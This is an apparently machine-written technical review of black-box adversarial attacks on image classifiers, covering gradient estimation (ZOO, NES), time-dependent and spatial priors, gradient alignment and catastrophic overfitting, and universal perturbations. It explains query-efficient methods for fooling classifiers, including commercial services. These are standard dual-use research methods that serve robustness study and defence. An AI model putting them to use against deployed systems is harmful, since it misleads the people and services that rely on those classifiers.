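# Gradient similarity between nearby inputs and its use in black-box attacks

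## How an attacker estimates a gradient from a model's outputs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, usually with a probability for every possible label. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, and researchers have known since about 2013 that a change too slight for a person to notice can make such a network mislabel a picture. The standard way to find such a change uses the network's input gradient, a vector that records how fast the network's error grows as each pixel value increases. An attacker who can look inside the network can compute this vector directly, but one who can only submit pictures and read the outputs has to estimate it, and each estimate takes many submissions. Because an attack changes the picture in small steps, and the input gradient usually changes little between similar pictures, an estimate from one step is still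 informative at the next. Since 2018, researchers have used this similarity to reduce the number of submissions an attack needs.

### Classifiers, losses and kinds of access

The classifier receives a picture as a vector x of d numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Inception v3, a network often used in this literature, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so d = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203. It sorts them into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

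The loss f(x) is a number that measures how badly the returned probabilities fit the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which is close to 0 when the classifier is confident and right and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. The input gradient g = ∇f(x) is the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to each of the d numbers in the picture. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. Training a network uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the network's internal weights. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 268,203 dimensions, almost any two random directions are close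 to perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 1/√d, or 0.002, in size.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. The attacker's perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed under a stated norm. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change all 268,203 numbers in the image by up to a twentieth of their range. Under an l2 budget, the attacker can change a few numbers a lot or many numbers a little.

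Attacks also differ in what the attacker can observe. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual terms. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can compute the input gradient exactly by backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Each input sent is one query, and the number of queries is a main measure of a black-box attack's quality, because queries take time and often money. In 2018, one commercial service charged about $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so a million-query attack would have cost about $2,400.

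Black-box attacks divide further by what a query returns. A score-based attack uses the returned probabilities or scores, while a hard-label attack, also called decision-based, uses only the predicted label. A recent review, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), uses the same division and adds transfer-based attacks, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on a different model and submits it to the target without querying the target first. Most of what follows concerns score-based attacks, where the attacker can compute the loss from the returned probabilities and so measure how the loss changes when the picture changes.

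### Climbing the loss, with and without the gradient

A white-box attacker who wants a misclassification looks for the point within the budget where the loss is highest. Projected gradient ascent is the workhorse method (the literature mostly calls it projected gradient descent, or PGD, after the equivalent procedure for minimising). From the current picture x, one step gives

x′ = Π(x + η s)

where η is the step size and s is the direction of the step. Π is the projection, which returns the picture to the nearest point within the budget if the step has carried it outside. For an l2 budget, s is the gradient divided by its own length. For an l-infinity budget, s contains only the signs of the gradient's entries, because the best use of a limit on each separate number is to push every number as far as the limit allows in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker then recomputes the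 gradient at x′ and repeats.

Nothing in this loop requires the exact gradient. As Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, point out, a black-box attacker can run the same procedure with an estimate built from loss values alone. The basic tool is the finite difference. Take a direction v of length 1 and a small distance h, and compare the loss at two nearby points:

slope along v ≈ (f(x + hv) − f(x)) / h

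The true slope along v is the inner product of the gradient g and v, so each finite difference estimates only the gradient's component along v.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on how quickly the gradient changes between nearby inputs. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) bounds the error by Lh/2, where h is the step size and the smoothness constant L is the largest rate at which the gradient can change per unit of distance. Reducing h therefore reduces the error, but when h is too small, rounding and noise in the outputs obscure the difference between the two losses, so in practice the attacker tunes h.

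To recover the whole gradient this way, the attacker sets v to each pixel axis in turn, raising one number in the picture and leaving the rest unchanged. This takes one query for the unaltered picture and one for each coordinate, which comes to 268,204 queries for Inception v3. The result is the gradient at only one point. An attack usually needs many steps, and each step changes the picture and requires a new gradient.

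### ZOO and NES

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to use finite differences in a gradient-based black-box attack on a neural network. The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which uses function values without derivatives. The attack uses the symmetric finite difference, (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h, which is more accurate than the one-sided form and takes two queries per coordinate. By the paper's count, a full gradient for Inception v3 therefore takes 536,406 evaluations.

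They avoided this by never computing a full gradient. Each iteration of ZOO picks 128 coordinates, estimates the slope along each and updates only those. For the large ImageNet pictures, they also reduced the number of values to optimise, using a perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and enlarging it to full size before adding it to the picture. In untargeted attacks on 150 ImageNet images, this caused misclassification in 88.9% of cases within 1,500 iterations, with an average l2 perturbation about three times as large as that of a strong white-box attack. At two queries per coordinate, 1,500 iterations take 384,000 queries. A targeted attack took far more. To get a picture of a bagel classified as a "grand piano", Chen and colleagues needed 15,227 iterations before the first success, or about 3.9 million queries at the same rate.

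ZOO already carried some information between steps by keeping running averages of past slopes for each coordinate. Chen and colleagues found that these averages became outdated. Discarding the averages after the attack first succeeded on the bagel picture made the final perturbation slightly smaller (3.43 against 3.48 in l2 norm). This is a small effect on one image, but it was an early sign that gradient information becomes less useful as it ages.

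A year later Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, replaced pixel axes with random directions. Their method, NES (natural evolution strategies), starts from a blurred version of the loss: the average of f over a cloud of Gaussian noise of width σ centred on the picture. The gradient of this average has a convenient form, because it equals the average of the noise vectors, each multiplied by the loss at the point to which it leads and divided by σ. The attacker can therefore estimate it by sampling. NES draws n random vectors u, queries the classifier on both sides of the picture along each one, and computes

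ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) × the sum over all u of [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] u

Each term in the NES estimate is a random direction multiplied by the measured slope along it. NES is therefore a random-direction estimator that uses finite differences like ZOO's. RGF (random gradient-free), a related method, uses the one-sided difference. In the original NES attack, f was the probability of the target class, which works as well as a loss would.

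In targeted attacks on Inception v3, NES succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Each image had a random target class and an l-infinity budget of 0.05. The median attack used less than a twentieth of the queries needed to estimate a single gradient one coordinate at a time. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO. The comparison is inexact because ZOO tries to minimize the l2 perturbation, whereas NES stops as soon as it succeeds within a fixed l-infinity budget.

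An attacker needs far more queries when the model returns only labels, without scores. For this case, Ilyas and colleagues built a stand-in score by adding random noise to the picture many times and recording how the target label fared in the classifier's answers. Their attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. Hard-label attacks now need far fewer, though *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) still puts the number at up to tens of thousands of closely similar queries.

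Gradient estimation is no longer the only serious option for score-based attacks. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes a leading method that estimates no gradient and instead uses a simple random search, making square-shaped changes to the picture. NES is still used as a component and a point of comparison. For instance, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses it with 8 queries per step in an illustrative example.

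### How much of the gradient random directions capture

The accuracy of a random-direction estimator has a simple formula, which Cheng and colleagues prove. Suppose the attacker draws q random directions and adjusts them to be exactly perpendicular to one another and of length 1. (Random directions in high dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, so the adjustment is slight.) The attacker measures the slope along each direction, multiplies each direction by its slope and adds up the results. The sum is the projection of the true gradient onto the q-dimensional space that the directions span, so the attacker learns the part of the gradient that lies in that space but not the rest.

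Now extend the q directions to a complete set of d perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between the gradient and all d of them add up to 1. The directions are random, so none of them has a better claim than any other to lie close to the gradient, and each squared cosine must average 1/d. The squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient is the sum of the q terms that the attacker measured. Its expected value is therefore

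q / d

This derivation assumes exact slopes and charges one query for each direction, leaving out the single query at the unaltered picture.

With 100 queries on Inception v3, q/d is 100 / 268,203, or about 0.00037. The typical cosine is the square root of that, about 0.019, so the estimate is within about one degree of perpendicular to the true gradient. NES uses two queries per direction, so 100 queries cover only 50 directions and the cosine is nearer 0.014. The cosine rises slowly with more queries, and reaching 0.5 requires about 67,000 directions, a quarter of the number of dimensions.

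Choosing pixel axes at random gives the same average, q/d, by the same argument, so the advantage of NES over ZOO does not come from capturing a larger share of the gradient per direction. However, a random direction changes every pixel, and an attacker with an l-infinity budget benefits from changing every pixel.

A similar law holds for hard-label attacks. For B perpendicular random directions in m dimensions, *QEBA* (2020) proves that the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients at the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) is at most √(B/m) times a constant between 2/π and 1. Estimates on real networks can be less accurate than the formulas predict, because the loss surfaces are not always smooth enough for finite differences to be reliable. *NATTACK* (2019) found that the performance of NES varied across networks, and tentatively attributed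 this to unstable estimates on less smooth networks.

### Why a poor estimate can be enough

NES works even though its 100-query estimate has a cosine of only 0.019 with the true gradient. This is partly because a small step of length η in a direction with cosine c to the gradient raises the loss by about η × c × (the length of g). A step along the estimate therefore gains about 1.9% of what an equally long step along the true gradient would gain, but uses only 0.037% of the queries needed to estimate the full gradient. The gain per step grows with the square root of the number of queries used for it, so many rough steps raise the loss more per query than a few more accurate ones, at least while the steps are small and the query budget allows enough of them.

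In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues used the true gradient to test how accurate an attacker's estimate needs to be. They attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step using only the signs of the gradient's entries, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05. They set a chosen percentage of the signs correctly and each of the others to plus or minus at random. With a randomly selected 20% of the signs set correctly, the attack still left more than 60% of the images misclassified.

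Half of the random signs were correct by chance, so about 60% of all the signs in that test were correct. When the changes are small, the signs that were deliberately set correctly increase the loss, while the effects of the random signs cancel on average. The step therefore increases the loss by about a fifth as much as a step with every sign correct. That was enough for many images, because tiny changes to hundreds of thousands of numbers add up to a large change in the loss.

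A fifth is still about ten times what 100 random directions can give. If the entries of the gradient and of the estimate are distributed like Gaussian noise, a cosine of 0.019 corresponds to 50.6% correct signs, barely better than chance. The sign test therefore does not show that a single step based on 100 queries would fool the network. Ilyas and colleagues concluded from it only that an attack with many steps is likely to succeed even when the estimate is largely wrong.

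Repetition helps because the errors differ from step to step. If the gradient kept the same direction throughout an attack, the useful parts of successive steps would all point the same way and add up in full, while the useless parts, which point in unrelated random directions, would partly cancel. After 100 steps of equal length, each using 100 fresh queries, the total change to the picture would have a cosine of about 0.19 with the gradient, ten times that of any single step. On the same Gaussian assumption, about 56% of the signs would be correct, not far from the 60% of the sign test. If the gradient instead turned to an unrelated direction at every step, the useful parts would point in unrelated directions too, and the advantage would disappear.

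NES makes limited use of this persistence. It adds momentum to its updates, so earlier estimates influence how the image changes, but it draws new query directions at every step without favoring any direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Using far fewer queries therefore requires a prior, which is information about the gradient that the attacker has before querying at the current point.

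An attacker can use three kinds of prior information to estimate the gradient. A time-dependent prior comes from the attacker's earlier steps, because the estimate from the previous picture should still roughly fit the slightly altered one. Successive gradients had a cosine of about 0.9 in the measurements of Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry. A spatial prior is the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values, which reduces the number of queries needed. A surrogate prior is the gradient of another model that the attacker can inspect. The attacker can compute this gradient without querying the target, and it may point partly in the same direction as the target's.

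## Measurements of gradients at nearby inputs

A time-dependent prior helps only if the gradient at one step resembles the gradient at the next. A black-box attacker cannot check this because they never see a true gradient. Researchers with white-box access can compute the exact gradients at two nearby images and take the cosine between them. Published values range from 0.05 to 0.95, depending on the distance between the images, the direction from one to the other, and how the network was trained.

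### Successive gradients along an attack

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images. At every point on an attack's path they also computed the true gradient, which the attack itself did not use, and compared it with the true gradient at the following point:

cos(∇f(x_t), ∇f(x_{t+1}))

Here x_t is the picture after t steps. With the step size of the original NES attack, the cosine was typically about 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees.

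The attacker has only a rough estimate of the old gradient, so the cosine between that estimate and the new gradient is much less than 0.9. If the estimate's errors are unrelated to how the gradient turns, an estimate with a cosine of 0.10 to the old gradient has a cosine of about 0.09 to the new one, so it loses about a tenth of its accuracy in one step.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the measurement with longer steps, up to an l2 length of 4.0, and found that successive gradients were still significantly correlated. A length of 4.0 is a typical limit for the whole perturbation, so a single step of this size can reach the edge of the permitted region. It is about 13 times as long as the 0.3 steps NES took in their own l2 attacks. It is still a small change to the picture, because spreading it evenly over the 268,203 numbers of an Inception v3 input alters each by about 0.008, or two of the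 255 brightness levels.

A cosine of 0.9 between neighbouring points is not enough to determine how long a gradient estimate remains useful. If the gradient turned in a new random direction at every step, the similarity would shrink by the same factor each time, and gradients ten steps apart would have a cosine of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If instead every gradient along the path consisted of one shared part plus a local fluctuation that differed from point to point, the cosine would stay at 0.9 however many steps separated the points. The long-step test shows that some of the direction persists over the length of an attack, but it does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

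Another limit of the experiment is that the paper does not name the network used for this measurement, though its main target is Inception v3, a convolutional network from 2015. The cosine is also an average over images. An average of 0.9 could mean that every image has a cosine near 0.9, or that nine images in ten have a cosine near 1 and the tenth has a cosine near 0. Reusing old gradient estimates would work moderately well on every image in the first case but fail completely on some images in the second.

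The points come from an NES attack. NES's gradient estimates are almost perpendicular to the true gradient, so the measurement describes moves in nearly random directions. An attack with better estimates would follow the true gradient more closely, and the gradient may change direction faster along that path.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients along white-box PGD attacks, in which every step follows the true gradient. For a network trained only on unaltered images, the similarity was moderate at the start and fell as the attack went on. Two other networks had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. With a training budget of 0.1, successive gradients stayed closely aligned throughout the attack. With a budget of 0.2, they were much less aligned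 at first and became steadier later. These results provide some evidence that adversarial training can make gradients more similar along an attack, but a larger training budget does not always increase the effect.

### Gradient alignment

An attack path mixes the properties of the network with those of the attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, removed the attack from the measurement by comparing the gradient at a picture with the gradient at a random point nearby. They defined gradient alignment as

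E[cos(∇f(x), ∇f(x + η))]

where E denotes the average over the pictures x and over the random changes η. Each of the d entries of η is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, so x + η is a random point in a box around the picture. If the loss is exactly linear inside the box, the gradient is the same everywhere in it and the alignment is 1. An alignment near 0 means that the gradient at the picture is almost perpendicular to the gradient at a typical point in the box.

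They measured alignment while training ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. With ε = 8/255, a random point in the box is about 1.0 from the photograph in l2 distance.

The study compared ordinary training with two forms of adversarial training, one using examples from the single-step FGSM attack and the other using examples from a ten-step PGD attack. Before training, when the weights were random, alignment was already 0.85. A later section explains how the structure of such networks causes this. In the FGSM-trained network, alignment was 0.95 after about 20 passes through the training data, then dropped suddenly to 0.05. In the PGD-trained network, it declined gradually. The paper states exact alignments only for FGSM training and plots the curves for ordinary and PGD training.

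After 30 passes, the ordinary network correctly classified 94.0% of unaltered test pictures and none of those altered by a strong PGD attack. The PGD-trained network scored 81.9% on unaltered pictures and 50.0% under attack. The FGSM-trained network scored 85.2% on unaltered pictures but only 0.02% under attack, so its adversarial training gave it no lasting protection.

### How one epoch of training destroys the similarity

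FGSM training is attractive because each adversarial example takes one gradient computation, against ten for the PGD version. But a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs is certain to reach the highest loss in the box only if the gradient is the same throughout the box. When the gradient varies, the point with the highest loss may be somewhere else, and the network is not trained on it.

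For the first 20 or so epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the assumption held well. The average loss that PGD could reach was never more than 1.05 times the average loss that FGSM reached. Then, around epoch 23, several things changed within a single epoch:

| Measurement on test pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy under the PGD attack | 40.1% | 0.0% |
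| Accuracy under the FGSM attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |

Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The network became very accurate on the kind of adversarial example used in its training and lost all protection against other kinds. Its loss surface had curved so sharply that the gradient at the original picture pointed to a corner of the box that did not fool the network. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it could follow the curved surface to a point that did. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured the cosine between the changes that FGSM and PGD made to the same picture, and it fell along with the alignment.

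The collapsed network shows that nearby inputs do not always have similar gradients. It also shows that a network can be vulnerable without this similarity. A white-box attacker fools it on every picture despite an alignment of 0.05, because the attacker gets a fresh, exact gradient at each step. An attacker who relies on old estimates has much less useful information.

To find the cause of the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a far smaller network, with a single layer of four filters, using FGSM and a box of 10/255. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 3 × 3 for each colour. At each position in the picture, the network computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the grid and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Positions with a zero output contribute nothing to the input gradient.

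Alignment collapsed in this small network too, at around epoch 6. One of its four filters had become a version of the Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours to detect edges but also amplifies fine random noise. This filter's weights grew during training while those of the other three shrank, so it came to dominate the gradient. When the researchers set it to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse.

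The calculation for a network with one filter explains why noise has such an effect. If every position has equal weight in the output, the cosine between the gradients at x and x + η is

n(both) / √(n(x) × n(x + η))

where n(x) is the number of positions with a positive output at x, n(x + η) is the number at the noisy picture, and n(both) is the number that are positive in both. On an unaltered picture the Laplace filter's outputs were mostly negative, so few positions were active. Adding noise switched on nearly half of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of positions are active before the noise and 50% after it, and that half of the original 1% remain active. The cosine is then 0.005 / √(0.01 × 0.5), or about 0.07. An ordinary filter's outputs hardly change when someone adds the same noise, so nearly the same positions stay active and the cosine stays close to 1.

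In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters, but they prevented it by adding a penalty of 1 minus the cosine to the training loss, a method they called GradAlign. With this penalty, FGSM training at 8/255 reached 47.6% accuracy under the PGD attack, close to the 50.0% from PGD training. This is stronger evidence than the timing of the collapse alone, because they changed the alignment directly and robustness improved.

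The collapse also depends on the size of the box. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255, and starting each attack from a random point extended this to 9/255. On ImageNet, with the larger ResNet-50, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. At 2/255 and 4/255, alignment declined slowly, as under PGD training on CIFAR-10. At 6/255, the version with the random start collapsed after three epochs, even though the random start had helped on CIFAR-10. The researchers could not check whether this was chance, because repeating the ImageNet runs would have taken too much computation.

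### Other evidence on the collapse

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, observed the same event through the loss itself. They asked how far the loss at the FGSM point departs from the value that a straight-line extrapolation from the original picture would give:

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ⟨δ, ∇f(x)⟩|

Here δ is the change FGSM makes, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A constant gradient would make this error zero. In FGSM training, the error jumped at the moment of collapse. In TRADES, an adversarial training method that uses several attack steps per example, it stayed negligible throughout. Because the error involves only one gradient, this result does not depend on using the cosine as a measure.

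Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found a looser connection between gradient alignment and catastrophic overfitting. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a larger box of 16/255. Alignment fell considerably while accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was still rising. That accuracy later dropped but eventually recovered, even though alignment was almost 0 by then. When they added the GradAlign penalty, alignment stayed high and accuracy under attack did not decline. They concluded that high alignment is probably sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but not necessary.

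The network was small and performed poorly by the standards of the field, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 pictures. Some of the apparent recovery could also reflect a weak attack, because PGD follows gradients and ten steps may be too few to find the worst point when the gradient turns quickly. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer a network's gradient alignment from its accuracy under attack, or the reverse. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* reaches a similar conclusion from its measurements along attack paths.

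### Local fluctuation and averaging

Networks with ordinary training also have gradients that fluctuate from point to point. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, came to this through transfer-based attacks. They suspected that the gradient of the source model, on which the attacker builds the adversarial example, contains local noise peculiar to that model, and that averaging would remove it. In place of the gradient g(x) they used

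G(x) = the average of g(x + ξ) over m random draws of ξ

Each draw ξ adds independent Gaussian noise to every number in the picture, with a standard deviation of 15 on the 0–255 brightness scale.

Wu and colleagues then measured the cosine between the source model's averaged gradient and the target model's ordinary gradient on 5,000 ImageNet images. They tested one pair of models with similar architectures (VGG-13 and VGG-16) and one with different architectures (DenseNet-121 and VGG-13). For both pairs, the cosine rose steadily as they averaged over more draws.

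This cosine compares the gradients of two models, so it measures the similarity between nearby inputs only indirectly. If the source model's gradient were the same at every noisy picture, averaging would not change it and the cosine could not rise. The cosine does rise, so it is fairly safe to infer that the gradient varies among these pictures and that the part removed by averaging is of little use against the other model.

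On CIFAR-10, single-step FGSM examples from a ResNet-20 fooled a DenseNet 71.6% of the time with the ordinary gradient and 90.0% with the averaged one. Both attacks used the same step size, so the averaging accounts for the whole difference. Averaging made almost no difference when the source was LeNet, a much smaller and less accurate network. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LeNet's poor fit to the data, which gives it class boundaries unlike those of the better networks.

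The best amount of noise was about 15 brightness levels for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. Less noise left too much of the fluctuation, and more noise included gradients from points too far from the original picture to represent it.

A simple model gives an estimate of how much averaging can help. It assumes that each gradient in the neighbourhood is the sum of a shared part and an independent fluctuation, and that any two gradients have a cosine of a. The shared part then accounts for a fraction a of each gradient's squared length, and a single gradient has a cosine of √a with the shared part. Averaging m gradients divides the fluctuation's squared length by m. With a = 0.9, one gradient has a cosine of 0.95 with the shared part, so averaging can add little. With a = 0.05, the value after catastrophic overfitting, one gradient has a cosine of only 0.22, but the average of 100 has a cosine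 of 0.92. Under this model, the gains that Wu and colleagues obtained suggest that gradients across their noise cloud had much lower cosines with each other than the 0.9 found along NES paths.

### Why the measurements differ

Distance is part of the explanation, since a gradient can stay close to its old direction over a short move and still fluctuate considerably over a longer one. The noise in the averaging experiment changes each pixel value by about 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1, between seven and eight times the change per value in the longest step that Ilyas and colleagues tested. Moving to a random point in the CIFAR-10 box of 8/255 typically changes each value by 0.018, which falls between the two.

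Gradient similarity also depends on the direction of the move. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far the loss departs from a straight line on 512 CIFAR-10 images, for an ordinary ResNet-18 and a PGD-trained one. In both networks, the departure was much larger for changes chosen by FGSM than for random changes of the same size, so the gradient varies more along a line that climbs the loss than along a random one. This agrees with the moderate and falling similarity on PGD paths in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, and with the high similarity on the nearly random paths of NES. It also suggests that a good prior loses part of its advantage, because a more accurate estimate leads the attack uphill more directly, where it probably goes out of date sooner.

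Smoothing helps the attacker. The cosine of 0.9 describes exact gradients at single points, but NES estimates an average gradient, like G(x), over a cloud of noisy pictures. Fluctuations over distances much shorter than the cloud's width largely cancel in that average, so it may change more slowly than the exact gradient. The size of this effect depends on the cloud's width, and none of these studies measured the effect.

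### Neighbouring pixels within one gradient

The similarity of gradients at nearby pictures is independent of the spatial prior, which concerns neighbouring pixels within a single gradient. In a two-class linear classifier with random weights, the input gradient points along the same line at every picture, so an old estimate stays accurate, but the values for neighbouring pixels are unrelated. Conversely, a gradient could vary smoothly across one picture and still point in a completely different direction at a nearby picture.

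Ilyas and colleagues measured the spatial similarity on 5,000 random ImageNet images. They divided each gradient into square tiles of k by k pixels and replaced each value with its tile's average, treating the three colours separately. They took the cosine between the tiled gradient and the original. The cosine remained relatively high even for large tiles.

The squared cosine in this test is the share of the gradient's squared length that remains after averaging. If the gradient values of neighbouring pixels were independent, about 1/k² would remain for tiles k pixels wide, and the cosine would be about 1/k, or 0.17 for k = 6. A clearly higher cosine means that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values. Ilyas and colleagues used tiles six pixels wide in their attacks, which reduced the unknowns for an Inception v3 input from 268,203 to about 7,500.

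They also tested whether the gradients were sparse, meaning that a few large components account for most of a gradient's length. An attacker could recover a sparse gradient from relatively few queries with methods from signal processing. On another 5,000 images, they examined the gradients of Inception v3 pixel by pixel and in two other standard representations (wavelets and principal components). The gradients were not markedly sparse in any of the three.

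Later attacks continue to rely on spatial similarity. For example, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) assumes in its analysis that gradient values within a block of consecutive positions differ by no more than a fixed constant. This assumption concerns the gradient at a single picture and doesn't describe how the gradient changes when the picture changes.

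Catastrophic overfitting may reduce both kinds of similarity. The weights of a Laplace filter have opposite signs at neighbouring pixels and sum to roughly zero, so a gradient dominated by such a filter would largely cancel within each tile. Neither the old estimate nor the spatial prior would then help an attacker.

### Transformers and current robust models

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2017. Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. No study appears to have published the cosine between gradients at nearby inputs for these models, with either ordinary or current adversarial training. The figure of 0.9 may hold for vision transformers, but applying it to them is an extrapolation.

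*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) provides the nearest comparison. It studies gradients at 10,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures for ResNet-50 and for the base and large sizes of Swin, a widely used vision transformer (Swin-B and Swin-L). The table gives the average sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

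| Network | Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 35.0% | 57 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 0.0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 56.2% | 37 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 0.0% | 2,408 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 59.6% | 34 |

Gradients in the adversarially trained networks were 50 to 100 times smaller. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this difference would not appear in the measurements above. It affects a black-box attacker because a finite difference over the same distance yields a correspondingly smaller change in the loss, which rounding and noise can hide more easily.

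In an ordinary Swin-B, large gradient values tended to fall away from the edges in the picture (a correlation of −0.44 with edge strength), and the gradients looked like noise. In the adversarially trained version, they tended to fall on the edges (+0.57), and the gradients resembled the picture. Such gradients may also change less between nearby inputs, because edges move little when an attacker changes a picture slightly, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not test this. The unsteady start of the network trained at a budget of 0.2 in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* is a reason for caution.

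Averages can also hide large differences between pictures. In the adversarially trained Swin-B, the average gradient size was 11 on pictures that withstood a ten-step PGD attack and 76 on those that did not. An average cosine for a robust network could hide a similar difference.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which compares the gradients of different robust models, points out that a cosine over the full gradient includes every pixel, even though robust defences suppress the influence of many of them. The same objection applies to comparisons between nearby inputs, where the cosine over the full gradient may differ from the similarity over the pixels that an attacker can exploit.

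*Semantic Router* (2025) provides some indirect evidence for newer systems. It tested whether the internal representation of a picture, in models that process both pictures and text, changes linearly as the input changes. At a step magnitude of 2, the linear prediction still had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the actual representation, and it became less accurate for larger steps. This makes it plausible that such models also behave almost linearly over short distances. However, the test measured the values a network computes rather than its gradients, and small fluctuations in those values can still sharply change the gradient's direction.

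## Similarity between different images

The images compared so far were close together, either steps of one attack or noisy copies of one photograph. Different photographs are much further apart. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an ImageNet photograph has an average l2 norm of about 50,000, and two unrelated ones typically differ by tens of thousands, while the longest step over which Ilyas and colleagues compared gradients was about 1,000. Across the distance between two photographs, even a gradient that turns gradually could end up pointing anywhere, so any remaining similarity must come from directions to which the network is sensitive at most images.

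### One change that fools a network on most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave the best-known evidence that such directions exist. They looked for a single vector v, within a perturbation budget ξ, that changes a network's label for most natural images x:

P(label of x + v ≠ label of x) ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ

δ is the share of images that may keep their label. To build v, they took 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and started from v = 0. They added the current v to each image in turn and checked the label. If the label had not changed, they found the smallest further change that would move the image across the decision boundary, added that change to v, and projected the result back into the budget. They repeated passes over the images until v fooled enough of them. The procedure is white-box because finding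 the smallest change requires the network's gradients.

They then tested v on 50,000 images not used to construct it. With an l-infinity budget of 10 brightness levels, it changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six convolutional networks they attacked. A vector built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled one of the networks, GoogLeNet, on more than 30% of the test images. A vector built on VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses a different method that also needs relatively few images. It takes the matrix of derivatives of a hidden layer's values with respect to the pixels, and looks for the change that this matrix amplifies most.

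Most images do not appear to have the same gradient. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images and built v again, they got a different vector. Among five vectors built this way for GoogLeNet, no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. If one gradient direction had dominated at most images, the procedure should have returned nearly the same vector every time. They also found that the altered images mostly received one of a few "dominant" labels, which they suspect occupy large regions of image space.

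### The singular-value test

For CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, a universal perturbation with an l2 length of 2,000 fooled the network on 85% of images, while a random vector of the same length fooled it on 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that the decision boundary must have related orientations near different images. If the orientations were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as long as the random noise that fools the network on most images, roughly 20,000.

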